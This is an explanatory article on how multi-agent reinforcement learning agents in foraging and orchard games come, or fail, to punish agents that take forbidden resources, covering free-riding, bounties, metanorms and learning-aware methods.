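# How learning agents come to police forbidden resources in foraging games

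## The policing task and its basic concepts

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, share an environment and learn by trial and error to collect more numerical rewards. Much of this research uses foraging games, small two-dimensional worlds where agents move around and earn points by eating berries or apples. In some of these games, certain food is a forbidden resource: agents can physically take it, but the rules of the game or the group prohibit this, usually because it does harm. Only other agents can protect the resource, by punishing offenders. An offender is an agent that takes a forbidden resource or breaks another of the group's rules, and an enforcer is an agent that punishes or reports an offender. Researchers use these games to study whether a group of self-interested learners can come to police itself.

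### The Foraging task

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact example called Foraging. Twelve agents share a 10-by-10 grid. Common agents collect berries worth 3 points each. Special agents can harvest forbidden berries worth 4 points, but doing so permanently reduces the value of common berries to 1 point each. Agents can punish one another. At full strength, a punishment takes 0.7 points from the offender (the fine) and 0.7 points from the enforcer (the punishment cost).

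The offender gains 4 points at once, but every common berry that anyone eats afterwards yields 2 points less than before. After two more common berries, the group has lost as much as the offender gained, and the losses keep growing, which is why the berry is worth forbidding. The description implies that a single harvest brings the value of common berries down to 1. If so, a second forbidden berry does no further harm, and punishing whoever takes it repairs nothing in that round of play. The punishment can help only by making offenders less likely to take the first forbidden berry in later rounds.

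Tang and colleagues credit the task to *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, January 2022). The 2022 game differs a good deal from Tang and colleagues' game. Its world measures 33 by 12 squares, and eight agents from a population of twelve play in each episode of 1,000 time steps. Berries come in 24 colours and are all worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent starts to earn 1 point per berry instead of 4. There are no special agents, the poison harms only the agent that eats it, and berries grow back so fast that agents hardly compete for them.

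Foraging and the 2022 game both have a forbidden berry and a drop to 1 point, but the berry harms the group in Foraging and the eater in the 2022 game. A rule against the berry therefore protects common agents from special ones in Foraging, rather than protecting agents from their own mistakes as it does in the 2022 game, so a result in one game may not hold in the other. Other test games also have actions that harm everyone. In one environment of *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of such games, every agent loses 0.2 points when an agent eats an orange mushroom.

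### Games, policies and returns

The formal model for all these tasks is the partially observed Markov game. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, which includes the position of every agent and berry. Each agent $i$ receives an observation $o^i$ of part of that state and chooses an action $a^i$. The world then moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, \vec{a})$, where $\vec{a}$ is the joint action of all the agents, and each agent receives its own reward. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the joint action. Partial observation matters a great deal for policing because agents can miss offences. In the 2022 game, each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares centred on itself, so an offence outside every other agent's window has no witness.

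A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action for each observation, $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$. In both berry games a neural network holds the policy, and training adjusts the network so that rewarding actions become more likely. What the agent tries to maximise is its expected discounted return,

$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r^i_t\right],$$

where $r^i_t$ is its reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks rewards that lie further in the future. Köster and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99. At that setting a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today, and 100 steps happens to be the delay of the poison. Even an agent that foresaw the poison perfectly would therefore weigh the first lost points at little more than a third of their face value.

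An independent learner updates its policy from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. It has no access to their rewards or networks. The twelve agents in the 2022 population learn this way, each with a separate network. Köster and colleagues compare this arrangement to noncooperative games in economics. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) applies the same protocol to a larger group of 24 agents, all of which play in every episode.

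A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual gains by acting selfishly, although everyone would be better off if all held back. When $k$ of the other $n-1$ agents refrain, an agent's payoff is $u(\text{take}, k)$ if it takes and $u(\text{refrain}, k)$ if it refrains. In the strict case, taking always gives the higher payoff, $u(\text{take}, k) > u(\text{refrain}, k)$ for every $k$, yet each agent gets more when all refrain than when all take, $u(\text{refrain}, n-1) > u(\text{take}, 0)$. The HarvestPatch game in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) shows how this conflict arises over time. Six players earn a point for each apple they harvest. An apple grows back at a rate that depends on how many unharvested apples remain nearby, and it never grows back if none remain. The group does best when its members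 leave some apples unharvested, but in the short run any one player does better by stripping the patch. The conflict also appears in the training results of *SocialJax*, where agents that each learn from their individual reward often earn less as a group than agents trained with the same algorithm on a common reward.

Tang and colleagues class Foraging as a social dilemma, but whether it meets the strict definition depends on whether special agents can also eat common berries, which they do not specify. (They also do not state how many of the twelve agents are special or how long an episode lasts.) If special agents can eat only forbidden berries, degrading the common berries does not hurt them and restraint leaves them with no food, so the game is a conflict of interest between two kinds of agent. The game could be a dilemma for the special agents themselves only if they can eat both, because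 they then have a stake in keeping common berries valuable, but one agent's restraint is wasted once another eats forbidden berries.

### What the agents have to learn

At least one agent in the group has to know what is forbidden, and enforcers also have to know how to punish. In the 2022 game, an enforcer punishes by noticing an offender, getting close, facing it and zapping it with a short-range beam. It has to assemble this sequence from elementary moves such as turning left or stepping forward. Potential offenders have to know how to avoid punishment, which means recognising the forbidden berry before they eat it.

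Köster and colleagues separate these tasks by deciding in advance which berries are forbidden, so that they can watch how agents learn enforcement and compliance. Compliance here means avoiding what the rule forbids for any reason, including fear of a fine. Enforcement transfers between rules, because chasing and zapping an offender works the same way whatever the rule is, but an agent has to learn compliance afresh for each forbidden berry. The two skills also depend on each other. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) wrote in an earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, that agents will learn to comply only if the group has learned to punish reliably.

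When agents forage under the method Tang and colleagues propose, an enforcer can fine any agent within its view, so it does not have to learn to chase agents or aim a beam at them. The hard part is working out what to punish, because agents get no signal about which harvests are harmful. The method gives each agent a separate network that estimates which actions of others lower its own reward.

### First-order and second-order free-riding

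First-order free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint or work while taking more or doing less oneself. For example, suppose special agents can eat both kinds of berry. One of them is a first-order free-rider if it spends half an episode eating 3-point berries, which have kept their value because the other special agents left the forbidden berries alone, and then starts eating the forbidden berries itself.

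Second-order free-riding means benefiting from others' policing without punishing offenders oneself. Suppose two common agents never touch anything forbidden. One fines offenders and loses 0.7 points for each full-strength fine, while the other keeps picking berries. If the fines work, both go on eating 3-point berries, but after ten such fines the enforcer is 7 points behind, more than the value of two berries. In games with a beam, the gap is wider because chasing an offender also takes time away from foraging.

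The distinction comes from research on public goods, where people contribute to a common pool and share the proceeds. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* describes punishing as a collective act with its own free-rider problem. In the evolutionary account in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, cooperators who do not punish gradually displace, over generations, those who do, until so few punishers remain that ordinary free riders can exploit the group again. Learning agents have no offspring, but a single agent can similarly stop punishing if its updates make this costly behavior less and less likely, and reward alone seldom prevents this.

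### The quantities that distinguish the experiments

The sizes of the fine and the punishment cost matter mainly relative to the reward from food. Some games add a bounty, a reward from the environment for punishing a real offender. Others make offences easy to see with a mark, a change in an agent's appearance that shows others what it has recently done. The designers must also decide who supplies the rule. The two berry games differ on nearly all of these points.

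| | Tang and colleagues | Köster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Anyone who later eats common berries | The eater, after 100 steps |
| Fine | Up to 0.7 from each enforcer | 35 |
| Punishment cost | Up to 0.7 | 20 |
| Bounty | None | 35 for zapping a marked offender |
| Visibility of offences | Only within an agent's view, with no mark | The offender changes colour in other agents' eyes until one of them punishes it |
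| Who supplies the rule | Nobody; each agent judges by the harm to its own reward | The environment |

A fine of 35 points is worth almost nine berries, so a single zap can far outweigh the gain from eating a forbidden berry. A fine of 0.7 is worth less than a quarter of a common berry. Tang and colleagues say they chose the smaller fine to offset the potential gain from an offence, but one enforcer's fine is too small to do that. Fines from several enforcers add up, so two at full strength outweigh the 1-point advantage of a forbidden berry over a common one, and six are needed to cancel the whole 4 points.

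The bounty changes the problem more than any other item in the table. An enforcer in the 2022 game loses 20 points for punishing a marked offender but receives 35, a net gain of 15, which is worth nearly four berries. Agents therefore have no incentive for second-order free-riding. Misdirected punishment, the punishment of an agent that has broken no rule, earns no bounty. The enforcer loses 20 points and the victim loses 35.

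These payments also affect how to read a group's score. The collective return is the sum of all agents' rewards in an episode. Köster and colleagues count fines, punishment costs and bounties in it, so a correct punishment lowers it by 20 points and a misdirected one by 55. Tang and colleagues report only the reward from the environment, before fines and punishment costs, so their score would not include the 1.4 points that each full-strength punishment in Foraging takes from the agents involved.

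Agents can learn from seeing punishments as well as offences. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) distinguish between games in which every punishment is public knowledge and games in which an agent knows only about the punishments it witnesses or receives.

### Normative order

The idea of a rule that the environment announces and ordinary agents enforce comes from social theory. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, define a normative social order as an equilibrium in which conduct follows a community's shared classification of acts as acceptable or punishable. Members expect one another to apply the same labels, and they can enforce them by disapproval, retaliation or refusal to trade, so no police force is necessary. Hadfield and Weingast call the order legal when the labels are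 issued by an identifiable person or body with certain attributes, such as publicity and stability. One of their examples is medieval Iceland, which had an official Law Speaker to settle what the law was, but no public enforcers.

Their model has two buyers and a seller who may cheat either of them. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade for one period, and only a simultaneous boycott by both buyers is enough to deter cheating. But each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, and the two cannot confer, so they need a public classification of cheating to coordinate their boycotts. This works only if each buyer expects the other to join in, and if the public labels match each buyer's own grievances often enough that it gains more than it loses by boycotting on the other's behalf.

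A lone enforcer in Foraging is in much the same position as the lone buyer, because its fine of 0.7 is small against a gain of up to 4. The marks in the 2022 game serve as the public classification, because any agent can see from an offender's mark that punishment is in order. Foraging has no such signal, so its enforcers judge by their own losses. That may be enough when all common agents lose from the same act, but it would work less well in a group whose members were harmed by different things.

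Hadfield and Weingast describe a legal order that already exists, and they say they do not yet know how to build one where there is none. A population of learning agents starts without one, acting at random and with no habit of punishing anyone.

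## Why reward alone seldom teaches an agent to police others

### The arithmetic of one punishment

Punishment in Foraging seems worthwhile even if it rarely prevents a forbidden harvest. Suppose a common agent expects to gather 20 more berries before the episode ends, values later points as much as present ones, and would see a single forbidden harvest permanently cut every common berry from 3 points to 1. The agent would lose 40 points from the harvest but only 0.7 from carrying out a full-strength punishment. If punishing prevented the harvest with probability $p$, the agent would gain on average whenever $40p > 0.7$, or $p$ is above 1.75%.

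But punishment comes too late to save the berries, so its only effect on the enforcer's score in that episode is a loss of 0.7 points. The enforcer still gains in the long run if the punishment lowers the expected number of spoiled future episodes by more than 0.0175, assuming that it has 20 berries at stake each time and that no other special agent takes the forbidden berry instead. Even if one punishment lowered the probability of an offence by only 0.001 in each of the next 50 episodes, the enforcer would save 2 points on average, nearly three times the points it lost.

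Ordinary training does not pick up this gain. Many learning agents use a policy gradient, which adjusts the parameters $\theta^i$ of an agent's network in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta^i} V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t A^i_t \, \nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid o^i_t)\right].$$

The advantage $A^i_t$ measures how much better the agent does after its action at step $t$ than it does on average from the same situation. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage counts only rewards from the same episode, and the formula treats the other agents' policies as fixed. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues call an agent that learns this way naive (*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, 2024). When a fine improves the offender's behaviour, a naive enforcer earns more in later episodes,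 but its updates credit the extra reward to its actions in those episodes, such as picking berries, rather than to the fine.

Punishing could raise an enforcer's total reward within an episode if each offence did new harm and offenders held back after being fined. But offenders learn to hold back only if enforcers already punish repeat offences reliably, and no enforcer does so at the start of training.

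### Why a lone enforcer achieves little

If special agents can eat both kinds of berry and only immediate points count, it takes two full-strength fines to outweigh the forbidden berry's 1-point lead over a common one. But a learner responds to its average experience, so the fines for each offence only need to average more than 1 point, or about 1.43 full-strength fines. If four common agents see every offence, each must punish more than 36% of the time. Below that rate, fines slow the growth of the habit of eating forbidden berries but don't reverse it. Once common berries have dropped to 1 point, the forbidden berry's lead grows to 3 points, which takes five fines to outweigh, and by then the group has nothing left to protect.

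An agent that starts punishing on its own therefore loses 0.7 points for each offence it punishes, without deterring the offenders. If the other agents already punish often enough, the group hardly needs its fines, and it scores higher by not punishing. Even in the long run, an agent has much reason to punish only when the others' fines fall just short of deterring offences and its own would make up the difference.

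### Punishing those who do not punish

The argument from second-order free-riding generalises this point. If agents learn to do whatever earns more reward, they leave the policing to others until the offences return. The argument assumes that some offences continue, because otherwise enforcers would lose no reward, and that an agent's own punishing does little to protect it.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the simulation and describe its rules in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Each of 20 agents can commit an offence that earns it 3 points and takes 1 point from every other agent. Others may witness the offence, and each witness can punish the offender, who then loses 9 points while the witness loses 2. An agent's behaviour depends on its boldness, which governs how readily it offends, and its vengefulness, the probability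 that it punishes an offence it sees. After every four rounds, the highest scorers leave two copies of themselves and the lowest leave none, with occasional random mutations.

Punishment in this game is far stronger than in Foraging, because one fine cancels the gain from three offences, yet policing still collapses. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations ended in three quite different ways, but he concluded that populations can be expected to spend most of their time with high boldness and very little vengefulness. Galan and Izquierdo's longer runs and mathematical analysis support his conclusion.

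Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. An agent that notices a witness letting an offence pass can give up 2 points to make that witness lose 9. Punishing an offender makes a witness lose 2 points, so punishing becomes the better choice once the witness's chance of being punished for letting the offence pass is above 2 in 9.

The threat of punishment for shirking gives witnesses a reason to punish offenders, but nobody has a reason to punish the shirkers. An agent also loses 2 points when it punishes a shirker and faces no penalty for sparing one, so the same free-riding problem returns. In Axelrod's simulation, a single vengefulness number governs both kinds of punishment, so an agent cannot spare shirkers while it goes on punishing offenders. A neural network can learn either kind of punishment without the other.

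Even with that help, the metanorm is fragile. Galan and Izquierdo found that under Axelrod's own settings it fails to prevent offences most of the time in the long run, wherever the population starts. Longer runs, slightly different parameters or changes to arbitrary assumptions could reverse Axelrod's results. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, broadly supported his results but not his suggestion that the two kinds of punishment have to be linked.

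In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed a way to end the regress. Their model includes a strategy called the moralist, which Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, describe as an agent that always cooperates and punishes offenders, those who fail to punish offenders, and those who fail to punish non-punishers. Shirking is not safe at any level, because anyone who spares a proper target becomes a target. The drawback, as the title of the 1992 paper states, is that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)". Moralists could enforce a ban on harmless berries just as firmly. They also have to be numerous enough at the outset, which leaves open how they become so.

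Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tested these strategies with eight language-model agents who split restaurant bills and could scold anyone who ordered the expensive meal. Punishment reinforced cooperation, but the prompts had told each agent which strategy to follow at the start. The experiment therefore tests how punishing strategies fare once they exist.

Moving the problem up a level can still make it smaller, because a group that mostly obeys has few offences to punish and even fewer shirkers. If agents lapse 1% of the time at each level, one opportunity in 100 leads to an offence, and a given witness fails to punish at one opportunity in 10,000. An agent therefore gains almost no reward by refusing to punish shirkers. Henrich and Boyd (2001) argue in *Why People Punish Defectors* that a weak tendency to copy the majority is then enough to sustain punishment that lowers the punisher's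 own payoff. Independent learners, however, do not copy the majority. Such a small difference in reward gives them little training signal, and chance can easily erode a habit that reward barely affects. They would also have to distinguish a witness that shirked from an agent that never saw the offence, which is hard when each agent sees only part of the map.

### How punishment costs affect whether policing can start

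Recent evolutionary models show that the cost of punishment matters most while enforcers are rare. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, analyse a public goods game in groups of $N$ players. Cooperators pay 1 point into a pool, the game multiplies the pool by $r$, and everyone in the group shares it equally. In the basic version every cooperator also punishes every defector, so the model assumes second-order free-riding away. If $\lambda$ is the punishment cost and $\gamma$ is now the fine, cooperation spreads only when the share of cooperators exceeds

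$$x^* = \frac{(N-1)\lambda + 1 - r/N}{(N-1)(\gamma + \lambda)}.$$

In groups of five with $r = 2$, where each punishment takes 0.1 from the enforcer and 0.3 from the offender, the population slides into universal defection if enforcers make up less than 62.5% of it. This happens even though the offender loses three times as much as the enforcer. When enforcers are rare, each one loses payoff by punishing almost everyone it meets, while each offender meets few enforcers and is seldom fined. A population of untrained agents is in a similar position.

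Enforcers can reduce their costs by choosing where to punish more heavily. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) placed players on a grid where they imitate more successful neighbours. Some punishers always charge the same fine, and others double both the fine and its cost to themselves in groups where at least half the members cooperate. Defectors died out at fines about 15% lower than in a second version, where these punishers doubled both in mostly uncooperative groups instead. In the first version, they kept their costs down where defectors dominated and punished more heavily at the edges of cooperative areas, where defectors were easier to convert. With $r = 2.5$, enforcement still failed in both versions once a punishment cost more than about 0.7, where a contribution to the pool costs 1.

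Players on the grid never move, so cooperators and punishers can form clusters and keep much of the benefit of their own policing. Enforcers in Foraging lack this advantage because they cannot protect a patch of their own, and a forbidden harvest lowers the value of common berries for everyone at once.

### Reinforcement learners with paid and unpaid punishment

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) tested how much an enforcer's immediate payoff matters to learning agents. Populations of five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent learned independently and had separate neural networks for playing and for punishing, each of which estimated the long-term value of its available actions.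 Each simulation ran for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and they repeated every experiment 20 times.

Punishing cost the enforcer 10 points and the punished agent 3. The environment paid a bounty if the target had defected, and the size of this bounty decided the outcome:

| Bounty | Enforcer's net payoff for punishing an offender | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | No population learned to punish, and all converged to defection |
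| 12 | +2 | All populations converged to cooperation |

The smaller bounty failed even though some of these populations had another incentive to punish. Each agent had a public reputation, which rose by 2 for punishing an offender and fell by 3 for misdirected punishment, and in some versions agents used reputations to choose their partners. Evolutionary theory suggests that a good reputation can make up for what an agent loses by punishing, but it did not here. One likely reason is that agents choose partners only at the start of an episode, so any benefit from a better reputation comes in a later episode than the punishment that earned it. The benefit of deterrence in Foraging is similarly delayed. Even with the larger bounty, populations did not come to prefer partners who punished.

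With the larger bounty, the agents still took a while to learn whom to punish. When they could punish only their own partners, misdirected punishment was common at first and gave cooperators a reason to defect. Punishment of offenders began to rise after about episode 140, and cooperation began to rise quickly around episode 350. By episode 475, punishment in these populations had fallen to the lowest level of any version.

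In other versions, uninvolved agents could punish, either instead of partners or alongside them. These populations cooperated more, but their misdirected punishment never died out. Populations in which agents punished only their partners cooperated least but earned the highest collective return, with fines, punishment costs and bounties included. Enforcing the last few points of compliance can therefore lower a group's total return.

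The experiment compares only two bounties, so it does not show the exact bounty at which punishment becomes established. It also makes unpaid policing unusually hard, because an enforcer loses more than three times as much as the offender it punishes (in Axelrod's game, the offender loses 4.5 times as much as the enforcer). The agents also receive information about who has offended, which learners in Foraging have to work out for themselves.

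### Obstacles during training

When an agent must fire a beam to punish, it can lose far more reward from missed foraging than from punishing. If it eats a 3-point berry every five steps and spends 15 steps chasing an offender, it gives up 9 points, almost 13 times the 0.7-point penalty for punishing in Foraging. The gradient reflects this whole loss because it all falls within the episode.

Untrained agents also zap at random, and they mostly learn to stop. Each zap immediately reduces the agent's reward, but offenders take time to change their behaviour, so zapping can become rare before it deters anyone. A bounty helps only if enough zaps hit the right target. In the 2022 game of Köster and colleagues, a zap nets 15 points if it hits a marked offender and loses 20 if it hits anyone else, so indiscriminate zapping gains points on average only when more than 57% of the agents it hits are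 marked. With the larger bounty in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, the threshold is 83%. Widespread offending can therefore make it easier to learn to punish, and Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the high rate of defection had this effect in their partner-punishing populations.

Enforcers also have to learn to punish reliably before other agents learn to comply, but they gain nothing from punishing until offenders can connect the fine with the forbidden berry. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's partner-punishing populations, accurate punishment rose about 200 episodes before cooperation did. The bounty kept enforcers punishing during that time. Without it, they would have had time to learn that punishing was not worthwhile.

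When punishment deters offences, enforcers have fewer offences to learn from. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations, punishment fell almost in step with the rise in cooperation. This eased the pressure on the remaining defectors, and about 10% of the population kept defecting where agents punished only their partners. Without partner selection, defection and punishment rose and fell in small cycles after episode 750. Neural networks can also lose a skill they no longer use, so a group may be unprepared when an offender reappears.

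Finally, agents can use a beam that freezes or removes its target for more than policing. In some orchard games, selfish learners zap innocent rivals and eat their apples, which earns them reward within the episode. Reward alone can thus teach agents to zap without teaching them to enforce anything. A high rate of zapping is evidence of policing only if agents zap offenders more often than they zap others.

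### Learning that takes other agents' learning into account

Learning-aware methods try to supply the credit that naive learners miss. The first well-known one was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let agent 1 be the enforcer and agent 2 the offender. A naive enforcer increases $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ as if the offender's parameters $\theta^2$ were fixed. A LOLA enforcer imagines the offender's next learning step and increases

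$$V^1\!\left(\theta^1,\; \theta^2 + \alpha \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of that step. A fine lowers the offender's return $V^2$ from taking forbidden berries, so it changes the imagined step, and this raises the enforcer's own return. When LOLA differentiates through the step, the enforcer gets credit for the whole chain.

Meulemans and colleagues point out that LOLA needs access to the other agent's parameters and has to compute second derivatives. They also found that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents cooperate when they look a few learning steps ahead but try to extort one another when they look many steps ahead. Tang and colleagues gave LOLA agents a punishing action in Foraging and trained them five times, but the special agents kept taking forbidden berries, just as they did among independent learners.

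Meulemans and colleagues replace the imagined step with real ones. Their agent plays a series of episodes against a co-player that updates its policy between them, and it maximises its reward over the whole series. Naive learners usually update on a batch of $B$ games played in parallel, so an action in one game affects the co-player's later behaviour in all of them. The method therefore weights each action by

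$$\frac{1}{B}\left(R_{\text{this game}} + \sum_{b=1}^{B} R^{\,b}_{\text{later episodes}}\right),$$

where each $R$ is the agent's own reward from that point on. For an enforcer in Foraging, the 0.7-point cost would count once, and the benefit of a reformed offender would count in every parallel game.

In CleanUp-lite, a two-player game in which apples grow faster when someone cleans a river and a zap freezes its victim for a while, learning-aware agents earned more than agents trained with earlier methods, shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less. They had therefore learned to keep the peace rather than to police each other. Second-order free-riding also cannot arise with only two players, because there is no third agent to benefit from a punishment that another carries out. The method also requires learning-aware agents to train alongside naive ones. In the prisoner's dilemma,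 groups made up only of learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce the idea to a correction of the ordinary advantage:

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k\right) A^2_t.$$

The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for agent 1 so far, $A^2_t$ is agent 2's current advantage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. When the sum is positive, agent 1 learns to favour actions that help agent 2, and when it is negative, actions that hurt agent 2, which amounts to retaliation. Suppose an offence has brought an enforcer's sum to −2 and that $\beta\gamma = 1$. A fine has an advantage of −0.7 for both agents, so the corrected value is $-0.7 + (-2)(-0.7) = 0.7$, and the enforcer becomes more likely to punish even without a bounty.

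Duque and colleagues tested the method in Commons Harvest Open, where seven agents eat apples that do not grow back once a patch is bare. Five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two agents that overharvest. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an exploitative agent trained for a billion steps scores 1, their agents averaged 1.63, against 0.94 for the best alternative. This result is from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The score measures how much the five copies ate, and frames from the games suggest that they ate more because they kept more patches alive for longer. This is evidence that the agents showed restraint even alongside overharvesters, but it does not show whether they punished anyone. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same correction to language-model agents, with the aim of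 making them cooperative but hard to exploit.

Two properties of the formula limit its use for policing. First, Duque and colleagues prove that the correction vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. If special agents always take the forbidden berry and nobody punishes them, common agents come to expect the loss. Their advantages are then zero, so the correction gives them no push to retaliate. The second limitation arises with more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for this case, which adds one correction for each other agent and multiplies them all by the same record of the agent's own past. An enforcer that has just lost out to an offender would therefore get as much encouragement to fine an innocent neighbour as to fine the offender.

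## Selfish and envious agents in a shared orchard

Agents will zap one another even without a bounty for doing so if a zap brings them more food within the same episode. This happens in Commons Harvest, a family of orchard games in which apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original version. Its selfish agents first ruined the orchard and then restored it by zapping rivals out of play. Later experiments suggest that this recovery depends on the learning algorithm.

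### The rules of the game

Agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Each agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 squares to either side. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and then the orchard resets. Whether an apple grows back on a bare square depends on how many apples stand within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
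|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never grows back |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains 1 point and destroys every apple that would have grown there in the rest of the episode. The game has no rule against this, but researchers have in effect treated the last apples as a forbidden resource and the agents that eat them as offenders. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, produced cooperative agents for comparison by blocking them from picking apples in sparse areas. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) also classes taking the last apples as defection.

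Each agent can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points from the hit itself, but the target misses the apples it would have eaten, and the agent that fires loses the time it spends chasing and aiming.

Suppose one apple remains beside five bare squares. Each square has a 1% chance of regrowth per step, so an agent that leaves the apple alone can expect a second one in about 20 steps. Waiting makes sense if the agent has the patch to itself. But if a rival will arrive in five steps and eat whatever it finds, there is a 78% chance that nothing new will have grown by then, and the agent will have given up its apple for nothing. Perolat and colleagues found that an agent alone on a small map learns to harvest sustainably, but problems start when agents share the map.

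### Three phases of learning

Perolat and colleagues trained independent learners with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-term value of each action and the agent usually takes the best one. They followed the group with four measures:

- Efficiency is the collective return divided by the number of time steps. This version of the game has no fines, punishment costs or bounties to count.
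- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. It equals 1 when all agents earn the same.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their apples. It falls when they strip the orchard early.
- Peace is the average number of agents that are in play, and not serving a time-out, at any step.

With $R^i$ as agent $i$'s return over an episode and $N$ as the number of agents, equality is

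$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lvert R^i - R^j \rvert}{2N\sum_{i} R^i}.$$

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and ate whatever apples they came across. They gained nothing from zapping and soon stopped doing it. Efficiency was close to its peak because the clumsy agents left plenty of apples uneaten.

The agents then became so good at finding apples that they stripped the orchard too quickly between about episodes 900 and 1,500. In a typical episode from the worst period, no apples were left after roughly 500 steps. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when they acted at random.

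After about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability rose again while peace declined. Agents learned to zap a rival when apples were very scarce and eat the apple it would have taken. They gradually began doing this when apples were more plentiful too. Every hit removed a harvester from the orchard for 25 steps, so fewer agents ate at once and the apples had time to grow back. Efficiency eventually rose slightly above its starting level. In a control experiment where agents could not zap each other, they often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

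In a further experiment, only one of twelve agents could zap. It took over a small part of the map, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside, while the other eleven depleted the rest. The zapper ate more apples than they did. In another experiment, all twelve could zap, but walls divided the map into regions. Where each region had a single entrance, rewards became much more unequal, because the first agent to learn how to exclude others could take most of the food. This advantage faded when the regions were equally fertile, but the other agents never caught up when one region was richer than the rest.

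### Policing a rule or defending food

Zapping enforces a rule only if agents mainly zap offenders, and it succeeds when offenders learn to hold back. The four measures do not record whom the agents zap, so peace falls by the same amount whether the target has just stripped a patch or has always left apples behind.

The rest of the evidence suggests that the agents were defending their own food. The lone zapper kept other agents out of its territory no matter how carefully they harvested, and being zapped did not teach them restraint. In the larger groups, the orchard recovered because zaps removed harvesters, and it would have recovered even if no agent had changed how it harvested. *Gossip Agents* (2026) interprets the earlier results the same way, attributing sustainability in the game to the exclusion of competitors.

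*Fairness over Equality* treats an agent as defecting if it zaps another agent that has not defected. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured what two agents earn in a similar orchard. Each agent averaged about 0.3 points per step when they sometimes waited for apples to regrow and never stunned each other, but only about 0.06 when they stunned each other and ate all the apples.

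The best argument for calling it policing is that property is also a rule. If agents learned to respect one another's patches, an owner's apples would be a forbidden resource for everyone else, and zapping a trespasser would enforce the rule. Perolat and colleagues point out that people have divided real fisheries and laboratory commons into territories. But a property rule needs other agents to recognise the boundary, or at least to help defend it when they have nothing to gain, and in the orchard each agent held only what it could keep by force.

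Self-interest also explains why nobody in this game leaves the zapping to others. Perolat and colleagues compared agents that used the beam with agents that did not, and late in training the zappers earned more whatever the mix of the two. Every agent therefore had a reason to zap, even though the group's total would have been highest with seven agents not zapping. When more than five agents did not zap, one more zapper raised the returns of the non-zappers and lowered those of the other zappers. The non-zappers benefited only as a by-product of other agents' competition for food. These agents face an easier problem than an enforcer in Foraging, where the benefit of deterrence comes in later episodes and the enforcer's training does not credit the fine for it.

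### Newer algorithms and different group sizes

In August 2026, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues reported in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* that they had reproduced the recovery with deep Q-learning, although they show only a single run. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method now more common in this research, never recovered from over-harvesting across different settings and even after prolonged training.

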